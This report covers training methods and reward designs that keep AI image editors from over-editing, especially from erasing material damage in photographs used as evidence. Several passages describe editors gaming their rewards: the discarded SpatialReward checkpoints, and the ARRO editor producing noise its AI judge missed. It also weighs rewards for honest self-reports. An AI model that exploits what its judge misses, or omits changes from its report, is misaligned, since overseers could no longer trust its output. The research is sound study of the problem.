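Training changes what an editor tends to draw, so it might help when confining the edit to a target region cannot, either because a scratch lies inside that region or because the request is to brighten the whole photograph. Two methods from 2026 reduced change outside the target region and improved the requested edits. Both used general photographs, and neither was tested for whether damage survived the edit.

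### Filtered before-and-after pairs

The simplest approach is to train on better examples. The 12 million pairs in *ScaleEdit-12M* come from open models, including Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit. An AI judge scores each pair from 1 to 3 on following the instruction, consistency with the original and image quality. To be included, a pair needs a 3 for following the instruction but only a 2 for consistency and a 2 for quality.

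Some over-edits pass these thresholds. If an editor adds a hat perfectly but also smooths the skin a little, the pair can score 3, 2 and 3, and a model trained on it learns to do both. The researchers report that 85.3% of pairs scored 3 on every measure. If that figure describes the final collection, about 1.8 million pairs scored lower on consistency, quality or both.

Training on the collection raised the editor UniWorld-V1's score by 35.1% on GEdit-Bench, a common set of editing requests for which an AI model grades the results. That score combines success at the requested edit with preservation of the rest of the picture, so it can't show whether the editor made fewer unrequested changes. Requiring a consistency score of 3 would be an easy improvement, although the judge might still give full marks to an edit that removed a scratch.

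### Pairs in which damage survives

A more direct remedy would be to add training pairs in which damage stays visible after an unrelated edit. None of the training studies described here tested this, but such pairs would be easy to make. For the request "brighten this photo", a developer could apply a gentle tone curve to thousands of photographs of scratched cars, stained ceilings and bruised skin. Each "after" picture would be a correct example because the curve would brighten the photo without removing the damage.

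For local requests, developers could adapt a common technique. Zang and colleagues explain that many training pairs for adding an object are removal pairs in reverse. Software removes an object from a real photograph, and the model learns to turn the edited version back into the original. If the original showed a bin beside a scratched car and the software removed the bin, the model would learn to add the bin and keep the real scratch.

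The developer would need to paste the original pixels back everywhere except where the bin was. Otherwise the removal might also erase the scratch from the "before" picture, and the reversed pair would teach the model to invent damage.

The collection should also include intact objects and explicit requests to remove scratches. The model could then learn to keep or remove a scratch depending on the wording of the request. A few thousand such pairs might have little effect among millions that teach repair, so an experiment should vary their share of the training data. Later training on human preferences could also undo the benefit.

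### Penalties for change outside the target

Developers can also penalize changes to pixels outside the target region during training. *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen-Image-Edit with 40,000 image pairs, each with a mask. On GEdit-Bench, PSNR outside the target, which is higher when pixels are closer to the original, rose from 19.5 to 20.3 decibels, but the editing score fell from 7.56 to 7.22 out of 10. The penalty may not have caused the drop, since the researchers had not selected the pairs for the quality of their edited images.

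*DragFlow* (2025), which covers edits made by dragging part of a picture, describes a similar conflict. A penalty on background changes competed with the edit, and the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. *DragFlow* therefore holds the background fixed and updates only the editable region, much as blended diffusion does. *MaskFlow* (2026) instead builds the mask into the training objective, so the model learns to generate inside the mask and preserve the source outside it.

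Like confinement, these penalties do not cover whole-image requests or details inside the mask. Wu and colleagues widen their masks to fit new objects with different shapes, which exposes more of the original to editing.

### How heavily to penalise an over-edit

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct "after" picture, only a reward that ranks the editor's attempts. A simple reward is

*R* = *S* − *L* × *C*,

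where *S* is edit success, *C* is off-target change and *L* is the weight of the penalty. The table compares three versions of the same edit.

| Version | *S* | *C* | *R* at *L* = 0.1 | *R* at *L* = 1 | *R* at *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautified edit | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.91** | 0.55 | −7.05 |
| Confined edit | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.845 | **0.80** | −0.15 |
| Near-copy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

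Training favours the beautified edit when the penalty strength *L* is below about 0.29, the confined edit when *L* is between about 0.29 and 15, and almost no editing when *L* is higher.

Wu and colleagues saw the near-copy problem in practice. Their reward combined an AI judge's score with a similarity score based on PSNR and SSIM outside the target. When the two scores had equal weight, Qwen-Image-Edit eventually returned unedited pictures. Training was more stable with weights of 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for similarity.

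They then added two rules that use the mask. For versions with a high reward, training penalises changes outside the target that exceed a set tolerance. For versions with a low reward, it penalises too little change inside the target. The masks are needed only during training, so a user can just type a request. The table compares the results on GEdit-Bench with those of Edit-R1, an earlier method that uses only the AI judge's score as its reward.

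| Editor | Editing score | PSNR outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 |

Edit-R1 made FLUX.1 Kontext better at following requests but roughly tripled its squared error outside the target. CoCoEdit improved both FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit on both measures, and cut Qwen-Image-Edit's squared error outside the target by almost half. Two similarity measures that were not part of the reward also improved, and people ranked CoCoEdit's pictures highest in a study of 100 samples. These results are good evidence that training can reduce over-editing without producing near-copies.

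*VibeEdit* (2026) similarly combines an AI judge, which answers yes-or-no questions about each edit, with a PSNR penalty for small changes outside the target that the judge may miss.

But a scratch is so small that, when change is averaged over all pixels, there may be no suitable value of *L*. Suppose a faithful edit has a success score of 0.85 and an off-target change of 0.05. Another version also erases the scratch, which adds only 0.0001 to the change, and the judge gives it 0.95 for success because the door looks clean. The faithful edit beats this version only when *L* exceeds 1,000, but the near-copy beats both once *L* exceeds about 17, so no value of *L* ranks the faithful edit first.

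A better measure for evidence would be the share of marked material details that an edit loses. *C* would then be 1 for the version without the scratch and 0 for the faithful edit, and any *L* above 0.1 would be enough. The studies described here did not try this measure, which would require people to mark the details in the training photographs.

A scoring rule's weights can also make the penalty for poor preservation small. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scores most single-image edits as 0.6 × edit goal + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × visual quality, each out of 5. An edit with scores of 5, 2 and 5 gets 4.4, while a more faithful one with 4, 5 and 4 gets only 4.2. The researchers use such results to choose further training examples, so these weights could influence what an editor learns.

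### SpatialReward

A reward can penalise an over-edit only if the reward model notices it. Long, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, found that an AI judge could pay so little attention to the original photograph that it was in effect grading the edited picture alone. Their own reward model has to locate an edit before scoring it:

1. It compares the two pictures and draws a box around each edited object.
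2. It writes a short explanation, with markers that link each comment to a box and another marker for its assessment of the whole picture.
3. It gives one score for edit success and another for over-editing. Both run from 0 to 25, and 25 for over-editing means that the edit changed as little as possible.

In a separate pass, the model sees only the edited picture and scores its naturalness and freedom from artifacts. The final reward is

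*R* = *SC*^0.8 × *PQ*^0.2,

where *SC* is a weighted average of the success and over-editing scores and *PQ* is the average of the two quality scores.

*SC* weights the scores for success and over-editing at 0.6 and 0.4, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which score gets the larger weight. A beautified edit that scores 25 for success and 10 for over-editing has an *SC* of 19 if success has the larger weight and 16 if over-editing does.

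The quality instructions still count scratches as artifacts, as earlier AI judges' instructions did, but the small exponent on *PQ* limits the harm. If a real scratch lowers *PQ* from 20 to 16, the reward falls by about 4%, compared with 11% under the EditScore formula, which weights *SC* and *PQ* equally.

Long and colleagues trained the reward model on 260,000 examples, with explanations and scores largely from stronger AI models. On EditReward-Bench, which compares AI judgments with human ones, its overall accuracy was 80.3%, against 69.0% for EditScore. Both models were less accurate at judging consistency with the original, at 67.2% and 59.4% respectively. Adding boxes that locate the edits, with explanations linked to them, raised the reward model's overall accuracy from 74.3% to 77.8% before the final stage of training.

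Training the editor OmniGen2 with SpatialReward raised its overall score on GEdit-Bench from 6.42 to 7.32, and its *SC* score from 6.88 to 7.64. Training it with EditReward, a rival reward model, raised the overall score to 7.19, but in the published examples the resulting editor changed more parts of the picture that it had not been asked to change. A stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, gained much less from SpatialReward, rising from 7.46 to 7.56.

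GPT-4.1 gave all these scores. Because *SC* combines edit success and over-editing in one score, it is unclear from the gains how much better the editors became at leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Comparing pixels outside the target area would have helped to separate the two. The researchers discarded versions of OmniGen2 trained past step 800 of 1,000 because further training led to reward hacking, in which an editor raises its score without making better edits.

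The boxes are also less useful for details the request does not mention. If someone asks for a new number plate, the model will probably put a box around the plate. It can detect a missing scratch on the door only by finding that change separately or by assessing the whole picture.

### Criteria in plain language

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for putting the preferences behind a reward into words. An AI model looks at pairs of pictures, one labelled as better, and writes criteria that explain each choice. The method checks that the criteria lead to the labelled choice, then merges them into one list. During training, the editor makes two versions of each edit, and an AI judge uses the list to pick the better one.

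The published criteria for editing could reward either preservation or beautification. One is that skin, fabric and wood grain should keep their fine texture. Another is to "introduce or maintain natural imperfections (scratches, dust, wear)" where appropriate, which covers faithfully keeping a real scratch but also adding one that makes an intact door look damaged. A third favours "clean, polished outputs with minimal visible traces of manipulation", which could reward making paint look cleaner than it was and discourage the visible seams that help a reviewer spot edits.

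The judge receives the original photograph as a reference, so it could still make the right choice. A criterion such as "keep every scratch in the original and add none" would make a mistake less likely.

Training with the criteria raised Qwen-Image-Edit's GEdit-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.85. Training with the same judge but without the written criteria raised it to 7.79, so the criteria added little. The judge's decisions also still depended on the order of the pictures. In a test on generated images, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the criteria agreed with people 92.2% of the time in one order and 64.4% in the other.

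The written scale in *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) is closer to what evidence requires, because any change beyond the request lowers the score. But a slightly over-edited image can still score 4 out of 5, or "good". An AI judge might well call the loss of a hairline crack slight, even though the crack could decide a claim.

### Rewards for identity

Some rewards aim to keep a person or scene recognisable. *UMO* (2025), which is about generating new pictures of particular people, rewards facial similarity as measured by face-recognition software. Such a reward could stop an editor from turning a claimant into someone else, but it would hardly protect a bruise, because face recognition has to work with or without one.

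*UniRL-Zero* (2025) has the editor make a change and then undo it, and rewards a close match with the original. In principle, this protects details the instruction doesn't mention, since an editor that has erased a scratch should not be able to redraw it correctly. But an editor that barely changes the photograph also earns this reward, because it has almost nothing to undo, so the method needs a separate reward for making the edit.

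Developers who compare versions of an editor only on realism and edit success could also discard the version that better preserves identity. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three methods of editing photographs of the retina. For two of them, a gentler setting better preserved the eye's identity and barely changed realism or edit success. With the setting chosen for edit success, readers judged one method's pictures to show a different eye more often than the same eye.

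### Rewards based on lists of changes

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces numerical scores with lists of errors. In its method, ARRO, an AI model compares each of 16 versions of the same edit with the original and lists the requested changes that are missing and the unrequested changes that are present. A second model merges these lists into a shared checklist. The first model then checks every version against the checklist, and versions with fewer of the listed errors receive a higher reward.

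The method puts the two counts on a common scale within the group before combining them, which prevents the more variable count from dominating the other. When the researchers combined the counts before scaling them, the editor's average EditScore was 4.35 out of 10, compared with 5.88 for the full method and 5.21 for FLUX.1 Kontext before the training.

ARRO also reduced average pixel change outside the target by 8.4% on 600 examples. Training with EditScore's own scores as rewards reduced it by 6.8%, but the resulting editor scored only 3.78. ARRO's main advantage over that method was therefore better editing, and it preserved the rest of the image only slightly better.

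The reward needs both lists. When it counted only missing changes, the editor over-edited and scored 4.09. When it counted only unrequested changes, the editor was producing noise by about step 170. The AI judge no longer found any unrequested changes on its checklist, even though the original photograph had disappeared. An editor can therefore learn to exploit what its judge fails to detect, which is a serious risk if the same kind of judge is used to check evidence.

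### Scoring an editor's own report

An editor could learn to write such a list and return it with the picture. Training it to do so honestly would require independent measurements. After each training edit, software would map the unrequested changes, and people would label the ones that matter. The editor would describe and locate each unrequested change so that software could match its report to the measured list.

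The score should penalise both omissions and inventions. Suppose an edit removed the scratch from the claimant's door and blurred the dirt on the sill. The table compares three possible reports, with a penalty of 5 for each omission and 1 for each invention.

| Report | Omissions | Inventions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No unrequested changes" | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Scratch removed, dirt blurred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
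| Those two changes and eight that did not happen | 0 | 8 | −8 |

If the score did not penalize invented changes, the long report would tie with the accurate one, and the editor could list every possible change each time. An empty report would score perfectly if there were no penalty for omissions. The higher penalty for omissions is reasonable because a reader can check a false warning against the original but may never look for a change missing from the report.

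Parts of this procedure already exist. In the final stage of training SpatialReward, Gemini 3 Flash checked the reward model's explanations. It was told to mark down any that missed real changes, described changes that had not happened or contradicted the reward model's scores. But Gemini is also an AI model, it had no measured list of differences to check the explanations against, and the explanations were of other models' edits.

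The best accuracy figures here come from Chen and colleagues' study of ARRO. Two people checked 565 listed issues from 60 groups of edits and agreed that 553 (98%) were visible in the pictures. They found no obvious omission in 58 of the 60 groups. In a separate test on simple computer-generated scenes, the method correctly reported no unrequested changes, even when the request included 50 colour changes.

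These results suggest that invented changes are rare, but they are weaker evidence about omissions. The two people could have missed the same faint scratch as the AI model. They also checked for omissions across whole groups, where one version's list can make up for a gap in another's, but an editor's report has to be complete for a single picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI model still has difficulty with subtle differences and with assigning issues to the right version.

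### Why an honest report is not enough

A report that the scratch is missing would warn the insurer, but the insurer still couldn't see how long or deep it was, or estimate the cost of repair. When a photograph is used as evidence, a report of a material change should therefore direct people to the original.

The reward should score the edit and the report separately. If a good report could make up for a lost detail, the editor could earn a high reward by removing the scratch and reporting it. A report is more useful for changes that do not affect the decision, such as a slight colour shift in the garage wall.

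Better still, the editor could avoid the problem by asking first. If someone asks it to "clean up" a photograph of a scratched car, it could ask whether to repair the scratch or only improve the lighting. If the request is only to brighten the picture, the editor doesn't need to ask. It should keep the scratch or, if it can't do so reliably, use a conventional tone curve instead.

An editor should refuse to add, remove or disguise relevant damage when the user says the picture is for a claim or a medical examination. It could offer to adjust the exposure instead. Covering a child's face or a number plate would still be acceptable if the editor confined the change to that area and marked it clearly.

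An editor should not refuse every request to remove a scratch, because most photographs are not evidence and someone restoring a family portrait may want that edit. However, the editor often has no information about how people will use the picture, and a fraudster has no reason to mention the claim it will support. Training could reward an editor for asking about ambiguous requests and penalise it for asking unnecessary questions, but the studies described here did not test this.

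### A test with marked damage

To find out whether any of this training protects evidence, researchers could build a test set of photographs in which experts have marked the material details. It should cover four subjects:

| Subject | Who marks the details | Examples of material details |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged objects | Repairers and claims assessors | Scratches, dents, cracks, rust |
| Wounds and skin | Doctors and specialist nurses | Wound edges, redness, bruising, signs of infection |
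| Rooms | Building surveyors | Stains, mould, cracks, worn fittings |
| Documents | Accountants and document examiners | Amounts, dates, names, signatures |

Before seeing any edits, two experts would examine each photograph and outline every detail whose loss could change their decision. A third would settle disagreements. He et al. similarly fix their checklists before the evaluation and use the same ones for every editor. Experts audited 10% of the examples in their benchmark, but they should check every example when the photographs are used as evidence.

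A sensible set would have at least 300 photographs per subject. If an editor lost no material details in 300 independent photographs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The set would also need undamaged subjects as controls.

Each photograph would have several edit requests. One would be local, such as removing a bystander, and another would be to brighten the whole picture. A vague request, such as "make this look better", would test whether the editor asks for clarification. An explicit request to remove damage would test whether the editor can still do so.

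The researchers would then train copies of the same editor in different ways: with stricter filtering, with training pairs in which damage stays visible, with a penalty for changes outside the target area, and with rewards based on pixels or on marked details. They would compare these copies with an unchanged one. Each method should get the same amount of computing. Each also needs several independent training runs because results can vary by chance, and Chen and colleagues did not measure that variation for ARRO. None of the training photographs should appear in the test.

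A method would pass if its editor lost clearly fewer marked details than the baseline without completing fewer edits or adding more false damage. A higher PSNR alone would not be enough. Results should be reported separately for each subject, since an editor that learns to keep scratches on cars may still smooth wounds.

The final stage would test whether the edits change experts' decisions. A new group of experts would see only the edited pictures and estimate a repair, judge the urgency of a wound, assess a room or decide whether to approve a payment. Other experts would make the same decisions from the originals, some of them twice, to show how much such judgements vary without editing. If decisions based on the edited pictures differed from those based on the originals by more than this ordinary variation, the editor would not be safe to use on evidence.
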